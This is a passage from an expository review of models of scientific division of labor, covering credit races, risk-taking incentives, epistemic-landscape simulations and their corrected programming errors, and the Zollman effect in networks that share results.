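Scientists also have to decide whether to leave their ordinary research for a big problem that everyone considers important. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, model this choice as a race. Each scientist has an amount h of "scientific capital," which combines her ability and her resources. If the participants have H units in total, her chance of solving the problem first is h/H. Her expected payoff from joining is

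(V − xd)·h/H − F,

where V is the prize for being first, d is the difficulty of the problem, x is the value of the ordinary research that a unit of capital would otherwise produce per unit of time, and F is the cost of getting started. The payoff from staying out is zero.

In their example, three linguists consider racing to decode an ancient inscription, with V = 20, d = 5, x = 1 and F = 4. Alice has 10 units of capital, Bob has 5 and Carol has 4. If Alice and Bob join, they expect payoffs of 6 and 1, and Carol stays out because she would lose 0.84 by joining them. A race between Alice and Carol would also be an equilibrium, since Bob would lose 0.05 by joining them. Bergstrom and colleagues consider the first outcome more plausible because Carol would lose much more than Bob would by entering by mistake. They extend this reasoning to larger groups and conclude that the scientists with the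 most capital will join the race and the rest will stay out.

Too many or too few scientists can join. An entrant considers her own chance of being first, while society benefits only if she makes the solution arrive sooner. Suppose, with more invented figures, that society also loses 4 for each participant and discounts the future at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time. If the solution is worth less than about 70 to society, net of the ordinary research that the race displaces, Bob's entry is a waste and Alice should work alone. Between about 70 and 150, Alice and Bob should both work on it. Above that, Carol should join too, but she won't, because the prize stays at 20 however valuable the solution is to everyone else. A prize that matched a problem's social value more closely would help with this shortage, but it would also attract more entrants who mainly take credit from one another.

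Bergstrom and colleagues also question whether publishing partial results always speeds up science. In one example, two microbiologists, Daniela with 10 units of capital and Elton with 6, want to know how a bacterium spread from songbirds to poultry. The first stage, finding the relevant mutations, earns 60 and costs 1 to start. The second, working out how the mutations act, earns 30 and costs 6. Both stages have a difficulty of 15. If scientists can publish the first stage separately, both enter it, but Elton then drops out because he would expect to lose about 0.4 on the second. If they can publish only the complete solution, the combined prize of 90 keeps him competing through both stages.

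Bergstrom and colleagues calculate a social welfare of 51.03 with publication of partial results and 55.28 without it. These totals do not seem to follow from the figures they give. On the same assumptions, the expected time to a solution is 2.44 units with publication and 2.31 without, so secrecy is slightly faster. But under secrecy both scientists do the first stage separately, and both pay to start the second. With those costs included, welfare is about 53.8 with publication and 45.5 without, and secrecy would be better only if the solution were about nine times as valuable to society. Sharing can therefore slow a discovery by driving competitors away, but the example is weak evidence that this is common. Bergstrom and colleagues also cite a field experiment in computational biology, by Boudreau and Lakhani, in which more people took part when partial results stayed private.

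### How much risk credit-seekers take

Scientists choose how ambitious to be as well as which approach to take. Heesen, in *The credit incentive to be a maverick* (2019), distinguishes impact-seekers, who take on high-risk, high-reward projects, from safety-seekers. Each scientist picks a probability of success p and a level of impact c. These choices determine her speed, λ(p, c), which is the average number of projects she can complete per unit of time. Greater certainty and greater impact both slow her down. If credit is proportional to impact, her expected credit per unit of time is

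p × c × λ(p, c).

Heesen proves that, under fairly general assumptions about λ, exactly one combination of p and c maximizes this product. In his example, a scientist whose skills suit safe work should aim for a success probability of 0.52 and an impact of 0.38, while one whose skills suit ambitious work should aim for 0.38 and 0.52. The mixture of types in a community therefore depends on the skills its members happen to have, and there is no reason to expect it to be the mixture the community needs.

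Giving extra credit for high impact is a natural remedy, but it makes everyone more ambitious without converting the right number of people from one type to the other. If credit grows with the square of impact, the first scientist raises her target from 0.38 to 0.53 and the second raises hers from 0.52 to 0.64. A community that has 30 percent impact-seekers and needs 60 percent would still have the wrong mix.

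Rewarding impact more steeply to encourage risk may also divide scientists less well among problems. Strevens argues that credit in proportion to expected impact divides labor best when returns diminish and each problem is worth solving whether or not the others get solved.

However, a scientist's expected credit in Heesen's model doesn't depend on what other scientists do. This simplifies the mathematics but removes the mechanism that spread out Kitcher's chemists. If impact-seekers had to compete for a limited amount of credit, each additional one would make the role less attractive to the next, and credit could influence the mixture.

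Gross and Bergstrom, in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (2024), give a different reason why scientists might be too cautious. The scientific community can see what a scientist has published, but not how hard she worked or how risky her project was. When a project fails, the community cannot tell whether it was risky or she put in little effort.

In their numerical example, a scientist chooses her effort e and her risk r, each between 0 and 1. She obtains a publishable result with probability e(1 − r), and a publishable result has an average value of r. Her expected output is therefore er(1 − r), which peaks at 0.25 when e = 1 and r = 0.5. If the community could observe effort, it could reward all hard workers equally whatever they found, and they would have no reason to avoid risk.

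The community cannot observe effort, so it has to reward a publication more than a failure. This encourages scientists to work, but it also leaves them worse off when a risky project fails. The community could compensate by offering very large rewards for the most valuable results, but scientists effectively set these rewards themselves, and they dislike having their livelihoods depend so heavily on luck. The scheme they prefer produces an output of 0.203, about a fifth less than the maximum.

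Gross and Bergstrom's proof that rewards discourage risk in this way covers only the case where effort affects the chance of publication but not the value of what gets published. A second numerical example, in which effort affects both, gives a similar result, though they cannot rule out exceptions. They also assume that all scientists are alike and that each does a single project. Real scientists can combine a risky project with several safe ones, which should make them more willing to take the risk.

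One possible reform is the registered report, in which a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the results. This protects a scientist against a null result, but her peers must first approve the design, and they may resist an idea that most of them doubt. Weisberg (2013), in *Modeling herding behavior and its risks*, simulated communities of scientists who herd because they are reluctant to take research risks. Incentives for risky research, similar to those of the National Science Foundation, had a small but significant effect on the community's progress.

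Competition, by contrast, pushes scientists toward riskier projects. *How competition propels scientific risk-taking* (Gross and Bergstrom 2025) models a contest in which N researchers compete for K equal prizes, such as faculty jobs. Each chooses a project with some probability of success p, and riskier projects yield more valuable results if they succeed. The K most valuable successes win. If everyone else chose projects with a 50 percent chance of success, a researcher could do better with a 49 percent chance, because her success would beat all of theirs. Researchers keep undercutting one another, so in a small group the equilibrium is a spread of risk levels rather than a single one. In a very large field, everyone chooses p = K/N, so if there are prizes for a quarter of the researchers, they all choose projects with a 75 percent chance of failing.

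Even when competition is mild, with a prize for everyone except one person, most researchers in small and moderately sized groups still take more risk than the ratio K/N would suggest. Risk aversion doesn't protect them from this pressure, because the prizes are equal and a researcher can only try to improve her chance of winning one.

Established scientists can often opt out of competing for elite journals. Suppose a specialist journal accepts any successful study and gives a reward of 1, while an elite journal gives 2 but has room for only a quarter of the researchers. In a large field, half the researchers choose completely safe projects and expect a reward of 1. The other half aim for the elite journal with projects that have a 50 percent chance of success, so their expected reward is also 1. Half of these projects succeed, which exactly fills the elite journal's places. If the elite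 journal gave 3 instead of 2, three quarters of the researchers would aim for it, each with a one-in-three chance of success.

This result qualifies Heesen's. Crowding allows competition for credit to divide identical researchers into two types, and changing the reward changes the proportion of each type.

The contest can encourage too much risk, however, because only the ranking of results matters. Researchers take the same risks whether a bold success is a hundred times as valuable as a safe one or barely more valuable. If results with a one-in-four chance of success were only 10 percent more valuable than certain ones, a large field with prizes for a quarter of its members would lose almost three quarters of its output by pursuing them. The incentive to take risks weakens when hiring committees and editors are unreliable judges, and if they could not tell valuable successes from ordinary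 ones, everyone would choose the safest project.

In the two models by Gross and Bergstrom, a scientist's incentive to take risks depends on their career situation, so the models do not predict that scientists are generally too cautious or too bold. Someone in a secure job whose colleagues reward steady output has reason to be cautious, while someone competing with nine others for three jobs has reason to gamble. If the two work on the same project, they may disagree about how ambitious it should be.

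### Unreliable findings and misdirected credit

In Kitcher's model, discoveries are correct and everyone can see that they are. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that the case for the priority rule depends on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate, that is, whether other scientists get the same result when they repeat the work. He doubts those assumptions because of research on the reliability of published science. He also argues that the priority rule systematically discourages replication, since a scientist who repeats a discovery gets little or no credit.

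The objection affects Strevens's reason for rewarding only the first success, which was that a second adds little. If the first report might be wrong, an independent success is valuable as a check. In the version of the ten-scientist example in which both approaches can succeed, the priority rule puts too few people on the favorite if a second success is worthless, but too many if it is worth as much as the first. The rule therefore suits fields where results are easy to verify, such as mathematics, better than fields where the only good test is to repeat a costly study. The objection also loses some force if runners-up keep part of the credit in practice.

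Rubin and Schneider question whether credit reaches the right person. Scientists separately come to associate a discovery with a name, with no central body awarding credit, and the person most of them name gets the prestige. In 1935, Grete Hermann found a flaw in a famous proof about quantum mechanics, but few physicists noticed. John Bell independently found the same flaw and published it in the 1960s, when more people were ready to listen, and he received the recognition.

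To study this process, Rubin and Schneider simulated networks of 100 scientists. New members tended to link to scientists who already had many links, so older members were usually the best connected. Two scientists then made the same discovery at the same time. One by one, the others credited whichever version reached them through the closest informed colleague, and a discoverer won if at least two thirds of the network credited her. Better-connected scientists won more often, although their work was no better.

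Rubin and Schneider then added two social groups, one of which had entered the field later. When a member of each group made the same discovery, the established group's member won 42.3 percent of the time and the newcomer 16.7 percent, and the rest were ties. The difference came entirely from the established group having joined first and having more connections, since no one in the simulation was prejudiced.

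Rubin and Schneider argue that such inequality can also drive the division of labor away from the optimum, but it does not always do so. Suppose that five of the ten scientists in the running example are well connected, and that each of them gets 2.5 times as much credit as a poorly connected colleague on the same approach. In one equilibrium, the well-connected scientists all work on the favorite and the others all work on the long shot. The community's chance of success is then 0.699, compared with 0.681 under equal shares, but each well-connected scientist has twice as good a chance at the prize as each of the others. Bergstrom and colleagues cite Kleinberg and Oren, who showed that seemingly unfair credit, such as extra recognition for people who are already famous, can support an efficient distribution of scientists over problems. Unequal credit therefore undermines Strevens's claim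 that the priority rule is fair more clearly than his claim that it is efficient.

### When credit still spreads effort well

To divide their effort well, scientists most need at least a rough idea of how many others are working on each approach. The simulations suggest that this matters more than agreement about each approach's chance of success. Muldoon and Weisberg accept that the field was small enough for scientists to know this during the race for the structure of DNA, but they doubt that many modern fields are like it.

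Scientists' errors about an approach's chances of success do less harm when they differ from person to person, because some scientists will then overrate the approach that others neglect. A shared error is more dangerous, but less so in a large community, where crowding in the favored approach can push some scientists toward the neglected one. This helps only if the first few to switch can contribute without waiting for many others to join.

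For credit to divide effort well, it must also depend at least partly on what the community gains. If findings are unreliable or credit goes to the wrong people, scientists may still spread out to avoid crowding, but the rewards guiding their choices will no longer reflect the value of their work.

A single reward scheme may not be able to meet every condition at once. Proportional credit conflicts with extra credit for risky work, and Heesen also points to his earlier argument that scientists will share intermediate results if credit is proportional to the difficulty of the task. Nobody has yet worked out which scheme would be best overall.

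## Simulations of scientists searching an epistemic landscape

Kitcher's and Strevens's scientists choose from a fixed list of approaches whose chances of success they already know, but researchers often have no such list. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) simulated scientists who learn how valuable an approach is only by trying it or by seeing what others have found. These scientists receive no credit, and each has a fixed habit of searching. The simulations therefore test which habits help a community, but not whether the desire for credit would lead scientists to adopt them.

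Weisberg and Muldoon had in mind research in which each project builds on earlier ones and no discovery brought the topic to an end, unlike the race to find the structure of DNA. In their example, one group of chemists synthesized new DNA bases, another built such bases into a strand called xDNA, and a third studied the molecules by computer. Weisberg and Muldoon think most scientific progress happens this way.

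### The landscape

An *epistemic landscape* is a map of one research topic, about as broad as the subject of a specialist conference. Each point is an approach, and its height is the *significance* of what a scientist would discover using that approach. Weisberg and Muldoon take no position on what makes a result significant, but they assume everyone working on the topic judges significance the same way.

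Their map is a grid of 101 by 101 squares, called *patches*. Its opposite edges are joined, so a scientist who walks off one side reappears on the other. Most of the 10,201 patches have no significance at all. Two hills rise out of this desert, each with the shape

f(x, y) = A·exp(−a(x − x₀)² − b(x − x₀)(y − y₀) − c(y − y₀)²),

where A is the height of the hill, (x₀, y₀) is the position of its peak, and a, b and c determine how steeply it falls away. The higher hill has A = 0.75, a = c = 0.02 and b = 0.01, with its peak at (25, 25). The other is slightly lower and broader, with A = 0.7, a = b = c = 0.01 and a peak at (−5, −5). Significance jumps abruptly from zero at the foot of each hill, but the size of the jump doesn't affect how the scientists behave.

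The scientists start at random places in the desert, and each applies her rule once per cycle. A scientist who visits a patch learns its significance immediately and without error. Research uses no resources, and a patch keeps its full value however many scientists have already visited it.

No scientist can see the whole landscape. Some, called controls, know only the significance of their current and previous patches. The others can also examine the eight neighboring patches and see which ones somebody has already visited. Weisberg and Muldoon compare the marks that visitors leave to publications.

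### Three rules of movement

*Controls* ignore everyone else. Each faces in some direction and follows these steps:

1. Move forward one patch.
2. If the new patch is more significant than the previous one, move forward again.
3. If the two are equally significant, stay put, except for a 2 percent chance of taking a step in a random new direction.
4. If the new patch is less significant, go back and choose a new direction at random.

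*Followers* prefer approaches that others have already tried:

1. If any neighboring patch that somebody has visited is more significant than the current one, move to the best of them.
2. If there are visited neighbors but none is better, move to an unvisited neighbor, or stop if there isn't one.
3. If nobody has visited any of the neighbors, move to one at random.

*Mavericks* avoid approaches that others have tried:

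1. If the current patch is at least as significant as the previous one, move to a random unvisited neighbor.
2. If there are no unvisited neighbors, move to a more significant one, or stop if there isn't one.
3. If the current patch is less significant than the previous one, go back and choose a new direction at random.

As written, the rules make followers and mavericks behave alike in the desert. No visited patch there is better than any other, so both step onto untried ground. On the hills, a follower moves to the best patch that somebody has already reached, while a maverick looks for a new one.

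### The original results

Weisberg and Muldoon measured how long it took a community to find both peaks. They also measured its *epistemic progress*, the proportion of significant patches that at least one scientist had visited.

Ten controls found both peaks in 95 of 100 runs, taking 6,075 cycles on average and 43,004 in one run. In the other five runs, all ten apparently ended up on the same peak. Larger groups were faster. A group of 400 controls had visited 24 percent of the significant patches after 500 cycles and 69 percent after 10,000.

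Followers did much worse. A community of ten never found both peaks, and even a community of 200 did so in only 12 percent of runs. A community of 400 visited 17 percent of the significant patches and then stopped making progress.

Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99 percent of runs, in an average of 80 cycles. With 100 mavericks, the average fell to 37 cycles. A community of 100 mavericks visited 55 percent of the significant patches within 200 cycles, and a community of 400 visited 90 percent.

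Weisberg and Muldoon then mixed the two social types. Adding ten mavericks to 100 followers raised epistemic progress from 0.07 to 0.15, and adding ten to 400 followers raised it from 0.17 to 0.28. Because the gain was larger with more followers, Weisberg and Muldoon inferred that the mavericks were also helping followers get unstuck, by leaving trails that led to better parts of the landscape.

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) concluded that a few mavericks among many followers would be the best division of labor. But Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, points out that their simulation suggests it would be best if everyone explored novel approaches. Weisberg and Muldoon's case for a mixture depends on an assumption they didn't simulate, that mavericks cost more because they can borrow fewer techniques and less equipment from their colleagues.

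In the published figures, 100 mavericks make about twice as much progress as a mixture of 400 followers and ten mavericks. The 100 mavericks are also cheaper unless one maverick costs more than about 4.4 times as much as a follower. A ratio that large is possible in a field that needs expensive new instruments, but it seems high for work that mostly requires reading and thinking.

### Errors in the program

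Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, became suspicious because the controls were so slow. They simulated scientists who walk in a straight line forever and ignore significance. On a grid with joined edges, almost every line of this kind eventually passes through every patch. Ten of these scientists found both peaks in 99.8 percent of runs and took 1,855 steps on average, less than a third of the time the controls needed.

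Alexander and colleagues also tried scientists who wander at random in the desert and climb once they reach a hill. Ten of them took an average of 249 steps, about 24 times faster than the controls. The comparison is a little unfair, since the wanderers can tell which way is uphill and the controls must use trial and error. But as Alexander and colleagues say, that can't explain such a large difference.

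The explanation was in the original program, which Weisberg and Muldoon had made available. A control in the desert was supposed to keep walking in a straight line, but the program omitted the initial step forward. The control therefore did nothing in 98 percent of cycles and took a step in a random direction in the other 2 percent. The other types moved in nearly every cycle, so comparing them with controls was meaningless.

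The followers' problem arose because the program used ≥ where the published rule required >. This let a follower move to a visited patch that was only as significant as her current one. Suppose a follower in the desert steps from patch A to patch B. Patch A now counts as visited and is exactly as significant as B, so she steps back to A, then to B again, and so on forever. Only followers who started beside a hill or came across someone else's trail had much chance of making progress.

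Alexander and colleagues corrected both errors and ran the simulations again.

| Rule | Original program: ten scientists find both peaks | Corrected program: ten scientists find both peaks | Corrected program: significant patches visited by 100 scientists after 500 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% of runs, in 6,075 cycles on average | 100% of runs, in 107 cycles | 74% |
| Followers | never | 79% of runs, in 123 cycles | 23% |
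| Mavericks | 99% of runs, in 80 cycles | 75% of runs, in 121 cycles | 37% |

The mavericks lose their advantage over the controls, the scientists who pay no attention to their colleagues. The controls now find the peaks faster and visit twice as many significant patches. One likely reason is that controls cross the desert in straight lines and climb clumsily, trying many patches on the way up, while mavericks climb efficiently and stop at the top. Higher scores on Weisberg and Muldoon's measure of epistemic progress therefore partly reflect inefficient climbing.

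The corrected followers find peaks about as quickly as mavericks, as expected, because their rules are similar in the desert. The followers still visit fewer significant patches because they use one another's trails on the hills.

It is unclear why the mavericks did worse than in the original study. Alexander and colleagues started some of their simulated scientists in small clusters. If they did the same with the mavericks, the mavericks would have begun surrounded by one another's trails, which might have slowed them down.

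### Do mavericks help followers?

Alexander and colleagues tested whether mavericks help followers by separately counting the patches each type visited. Without mavericks, 100 followers visited 23 percent of the significant patches in 1,000 cycles. When 50 mavericks joined them, the followers visited 21 percent. Mavericks hardly changed the followers' progress in larger communities either. They added their own discoveries to the total but did not make the followers more productive.

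If anything, the followers hindered the mavericks. Fifty mavericks visited 19 percent of the significant patches when there were 100 followers and only 12 percent when there were 400. So the help to followers that Weisberg and Muldoon reported came from the programming error. A passing maverick helps a follower that the error has left stepping back and forth between two patches, but followers don't need this help when they move correctly.

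Alexander and colleagues distinguish diversity in the approaches scientists work on from diversity in how they choose an approach. A community can have the first kind without the second. Kitcher's chemists, for example, all reason the same way about their chances at the prize, yet they divide themselves between two methods.

Alexander and colleagues designed a "swarm" whose members all follow one rule based on how birds and fish move in groups. If a colleague is too close in front of her, a member turns away. Otherwise she turns toward the average direction of the colleagues around her, and then steps forward. In one version, the distance at which members avoid one another is so large that they never align. On a hill, each member also has a 1.5 or 3 percent chance per cycle, depending on the version, of correctly guessing the way to the nearest peak.

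A hundred members of the swarm that only avoids collisions found both peaks in 41 steps on average, compared with 54 for mavericks, and visited 99 percent of the significant patches within 500 steps. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the 99 percent figure with the results for other strategies is unfair, because swarm members keep moving after they reach a peak and the others stop. The flashes of insight also give the swarm information that mavericks don't have. But corrected controls, who lack this insight, needed only 42 steps to find both peaks, so a community whose members all search in the same way can still do well on this landscape.

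### Small changes to the follower's rule

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2018), in *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded*, rewrote the simulation in another programming language, FreePascal, to check whether the original results came from a fault in the software. They obtained similar results for all three types of scientist and for the mixtures. Their replication shows that the original code ran as written, but not that it matched the published rules, because they deliberately copied the follower's rule from the program, including the "or equal to."

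They then tried two alternatives. In the first, the rule Weisberg and Muldoon had published, a follower moves to a visited patch only if it is more significant than her own. This one-symbol change made followers about ten times as efficient. In the second, a follower may move to an equally significant patch but never to one she has visited herself. These followers were about 15 times as efficient as the original ones, although they could still copy their colleagues' approaches. Most of the original followers' wasted effort therefore came from repeating their own work.

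The choice of rule also affects which policy the simulation seems to support. If a community wants to try as many approaches as possible, significant or not, it should recruit more mavericks when followers use the original rule, but the number of mavericks hardly matters when followers move only to better patches. If only significant approaches count, the type of follower makes a difference mainly when mavericks are at most 15 percent of the community, which is the kind of mixture Weisberg and Muldoon favored.

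Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also report that both kinds of improved follower did better than controls, and conclude that a small change can reverse the advantage of learning alone over learning from others. This conclusion is doubtful because their controls made about as much progress as the original ones, so they were probably still idle most of the time. When Alexander and colleagues corrected both types, the controls did much better.

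They add that mavericks seem to lead followers to better areas even under the new rules. But they report only the progress of the whole community, which would also rise if the mavericks made all the extra progress themselves. Alexander and colleagues provide better evidence on this point because they counted the two groups separately, and they found no such help.

### Explorers and extractors

Thoma thinks the idea behind the mixture is sound but that Weisberg and Muldoon modeled it badly. Her example is economics in the 1930s. John Maynard Keynes proposed a radically new theory that lacked formal models and concrete policy advice, and younger economists such as John Hicks and Paul Samuelson helped to supply them. Hicks followed Keynes's lead by adding to his work. In the original simulation, a follower who moves to a patch that a colleague has visited more or less repeats the colleague's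 work. She discovers nothing new, since the results are already available and only the first visit counts.

Thoma also objects that scientists in the original simulation can see only one patch away and move only one patch per cycle. If a cycle represents two months of research, 400 mavericks needed about 33 years (200 cycles) to explore most of the hills, which is a plausible lifetime for a specialized field. But then a scientist would be unaware of work two patches away, which she could be doing herself within four months.

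In Thoma's version, scientists never deliberately repeat a colleague's approach, and each can see and move up to a distance r. An *explorer* tries to get away from other people's work. If nobody has visited any patch within r, she walks straight ahead, turning back and changing direction if she starts to go downhill. Otherwise she moves to the unvisited patch that is farthest from the nearest patch visited by someone else. An *extractor* finds the most significant patch within r that a colleague has visited and moves to the nearest unvisited patch beside it. If colleagues have visited no patches within r, she moves to a random unvisited patch. Both types move at random when no unvisited patches remain within r.

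Thoma measured how much of the landscape's total significance each community had discovered. When r was 1, as in the original simulation, communities of only explorers did best. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had found 15 percent of the significance, while an equal mixture of the two types had found 8 percent. The mixture was slightly ahead by round 300, but by then 90 percent of the significance had been discovered.

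The order changed once r reached 3. Mixtures did best, followed by extractors alone, then explorers alone. The mixtures' advantage was greatest at a range of 10, the largest limited range she tried. Adding explorers also made the outcome more predictable. After 150 rounds, the standard deviation between runs was 12.5 percentage points for extractors alone and 3.1 for a community with 40 percent explorers.

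A mixture works in these simulations because explorers find the hills and extractors then work through the surrounding patches. Extractors must therefore be able to notice the discovery and reach it. With r = 1, an extractor can follow a successful explorer only if the explorer passes right beside her. Thoma considered whether explorers' trails might be blocking extractors, but letting extractors jump over the trails did not make the mixture beneficial.

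Thoma therefore concludes that a mixture helps only if scientists aren't too inflexible or too ignorant of work unlike their own. Her simulations don't show which matters more, because r sets both how far a scientist can see and how far she can move.

Too much information can slow progress. When Thoma let everyone see and move across the entire map, a mixture still did better than a single type, but progress was slower than at a range of 10. The extractors apparently all went to the higher hill once somebody had found it, and neglected the lower one. Kitcher and Strevens studied the same kind of crowding onto the favored option, but here it arises without competition for credit.

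Individual explorers are much less productive than the extractors they help. At a range of 10, an extractor discovered more than four times as much significance as an explorer in the same community. A scientist who cared only about the significance of her own discoveries would therefore become an extractor. Thoma suggests that prestige, grants for novel research or the thrill of trying something new might lead some people to explore, though she left these out of her model.

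### Mixed habits in two recent simulations

Chacko, Park and colleagues (2025), in *An agent-based model of citation behavior*, partly drew on Weisberg and Muldoon but replaced the landscape with a growing network of about 1.2 million articles. Each new article's citations were selected using a combination of preferences for recent, high-quality, already popular and closely related work. These preferences were the same for every article in some runs and varied at random in others.

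Introducing random habits into a uniform population produced no conclusive evidence that any particular habit attracted the most citations, but it did affect how the literature was organized. In one set of runs, uniform habits typically produced two clusters of about 54,000 articles each, while mixed habits produced about 25 clusters of around 66 articles. The simulation doesn't represent which research questions remain unexplored, so it can't show whether the smaller clusters were better for discovery.

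Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Liquidity Agents*, simulated specialists, who each work in one discipline, and "arbitrageurs," who are meant to connect disciplines. A language model chose the agents' actions. In a community of eight specialists and two arbitrageurs, 26 pairs of agents worked together or made contact, and 16 of those pairs included an arbitrageur. The 26 pairs linked all ten agents into a single network, whereas similarity of topic alone would have left seven separate groups.

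That is weak evidence for the value of a mixture. The program favored contacts between the two roles, and each arbitrageur eventually met every specialist. The arbitrageurs solved no problems, because the program offered agents problems only from their own discipline and no problem was labeled "cross-domain." A larger run also had two arbitrageurs, so neither run shows how a community would have done without them.

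### How much depends on the landscape

In all these versions, as originally claimed, scientists who copy their colleagues' exact approaches leave more of the landscape unexplored than they need to. However, this follows almost directly from the assumption that only the first visit to a patch counts. If visitors could be mistaken about what they found, a second visit would be a useful check. Alexander and colleagues note that mavericks might then do badly, because they could spend a long time avoiding a peak that somebody had wrongly reported as worthless.

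The claim that mavericks search best is much less secure. It fails even on the original landscape once the controls work properly, and it might fail in other ways on other landscapes. *Modeling and Analysis of Scholar Mobility on Scientific Landscape* (2015) describes a landscape where research uses up the significance of a topic, and reports that mavericks benefit most when topics run out quickly, because early arrivals then have a large advantage. Avoiding other people's topics would be less rewarding in a field where a discovery keeps producing new results for decades.

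Learning from colleagues also helps only on some landscapes. Alexander and colleagues showed this with the *NK model*, which biologists developed to study how genes interact. In this model, a scientist's approach is a list of N propositions, each of which she either accepts or rejects. How much each proposition contributes to the height of her position depends on whether she accepts it and on whether she accepts K others. When K is large, changing one belief can change the contributions of many others.

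In each round, a scientist reversed one randomly chosen belief and kept the change if her position improved. In some simulations scientists worked alone, and in others they also adopted any change that had helped a colleague. When the contributions were random, this sharing made almost no difference. With 96 propositions and K = 8, for example, scientists reached an average height of 0.68 alone and 0.70 with sharing. A belief may help one scientist only because of her other beliefs, so a colleague who copies it can end up worse off.

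The result was different when a proposition contributed more if the scientist took the same view of the propositions around it. Good positions then had more in common, so what worked for one scientist usually worked for another. With the same N and K, sharing reduced the average time needed from 995 steps to 253, and the final height rose slightly, from 0.90 to 0.93.

These simulations compare sharing with working alone and include no mavericks or followers, but they give reason to doubt that a mixture would help on every landscape. Thoma's extractors succeed because the patches beside a significant one are usually significant too. Her results were the same with two, three or four smooth hills, but if neighboring approaches had unrelated values, an extractor would gain nothing by working near a colleague's discovery.

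*A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) calls the design of these landscapes "essentially arbitrary and unconstrained," which makes it hard to know how far the findings apply to real science. To use the findings to decide how many mavericks a field needs, one would first have to know whether similar approaches in that field tend to be similarly valuable. Scientists may have a rough idea of this in a mature field, but in a new one they would have to try many approaches to find out.

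## The Zollman effect in simulations of scientists who share results

In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, scientists learn exactly how significant an approach is by trying it once. In many fields, scientists learn much less from a single attempt, because chance can make a treatment look better or worse in one trial than it really is. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who face this problem and share their data with some or all of their colleagues. He found that a community can be more likely to settle on the truth when its members see fewer of one another's results. Philosophers now call this the *Zollman effect*.

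Each scientist in these simulations wants to use the better treatment, not to earn credit. She always works on the one she currently thinks is better, however many colleagues are already working on it. This strategy is *greedy*, meaning that she never tries the option she thinks is worse just to learn more about it. The model has no crowding effect, so any division of labor has to come from differences in what the scientists believe.

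### A choice between two treatments

A *bandit problem* is a choice between options whose payoffs a person can learn only by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit," slang for a slot machine. A gambler choosing between two machines wants to play the one that pays better, but she has to spend money on both to find out which it is. Similarly, a doctor comparing two treatments can learn about the worse one only by giving it to patients who would do better on the other.

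The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal studied networks of people facing such a problem in 1998, and Zollman applied their model to science. In a medical version, everyone knows the old treatment works half the time, but nobody knows whether the new one works with probability 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. Zollman set ε to 0.001 and made the new treatment the better one.

Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better. In every round she:

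1. chooses the new treatment if her belief is above 0.5, and the old one otherwise;
2. gives it to n patients (1,000 in Zollman's simulations) and counts the successes;
3. tells her neighbors in the network her result and hears theirs;
4. updates her belief by Bayes' rule, using all the results she has seen.

Under *Bayes' rule*, she multiplies her odds by how much more likely the result would be if the new treatment were better than if it were worse. If s of n patients recover on the new treatment,

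new odds = old odds × ((0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε))^(2s − n).

The exponent is the number of successes minus the number of failures. Suppose a scientist is 55 percent confident that the new treatment is better and sees 470 of 1,000 patients recover, when she would expect 501 if it were. Her confidence falls to 49 percent, and she goes back to the old treatment. A batch that bad is rare, but 46 percent of batches contain more failures than successes even though the new treatment is better.

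Scientists learn nothing about the new treatment by using the old one, because everyone already knows how well the old one works. If every scientist's belief falls below one half, nobody tries the new treatment again, so they get no more evidence about it and the mistake is permanent. Zollman argues that scientists sometimes face such a choice. They usually know what a long-established theory or technique can do, but they can judge a new rival only by working on it. Bala and Goyal's example was a farmer in Africa deciding whether to replace a familiar crop with a new seed.

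### How one unlucky round can end research on the better treatment

Zollman illustrates the danger with four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, whose degrees of belief that the new treatment is better than the old one are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. C and D therefore try the new treatment, while A and B use the old one. The new treatment is better, but C and D both get a mildly discouraging result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Each such result multiplies a researcher's odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

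| Researcher | Belief at the start | Belief after seeing both results | Belief after seeing only her own results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If the researchers share their results, all four end up with a credence below one half that the new treatment is better, and none of them tries it again, even though it is better. The probability of this happening in the first round is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. If D had not heard about C's result, she would have tried the new treatment again and had a chance to correct the error.

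Assume the same figures, and that every experiment on the new treatment has a 60 percent chance of an encouraging result. Over many rounds, four researchers who share everything have a 44 percent chance of abandoning the better treatment. If C and D worked in isolation, D would also have a 44 percent chance of giving up and C would have a 67 percent chance, but the chance that both gave up would be only 30 percent. Sharing raises that chance because it makes C and D give up together, not because it makes D's own evidence any worse.

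Complete isolation isn't a good solution either, because A and B would never hear that the new treatment works. The community needs some contact, but little enough that somebody keeps testing the treatment.

### Sparse and dense networks

Bala and Goyal imagined infinitely many people in a line, each of whom sees only the results of the two people beside her. Under mild assumptions about their starting beliefs, these people are certain to settle on the better option. Bala and Goyal then added a "royal family" whose results everyone can see. That community can settle on the worse option, because unlucky results from the royal family can mislead everyone at once.

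Zollman simulated small communities with three kinds of network. In a *cycle*, the scientists form a ring and each shares results with her two neighbors. A *wheel* is a cycle with one scientist who also shares results with everyone. In a *complete network*, everyone sees everyone's results, as they might if a field used a single archive or AI research agents posted to a shared forum. Each simulation ended when all the scientists were using the old treatment or when all were more than 99.99 percent sure that the new one was better.

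The cycle was the most reliable network, and the complete network was the least reliable. In a later reconstruction with ten scientists and an advantage of 0.001, the cycle succeeded in about 97 percent of runs and the complete network in about 89 percent.

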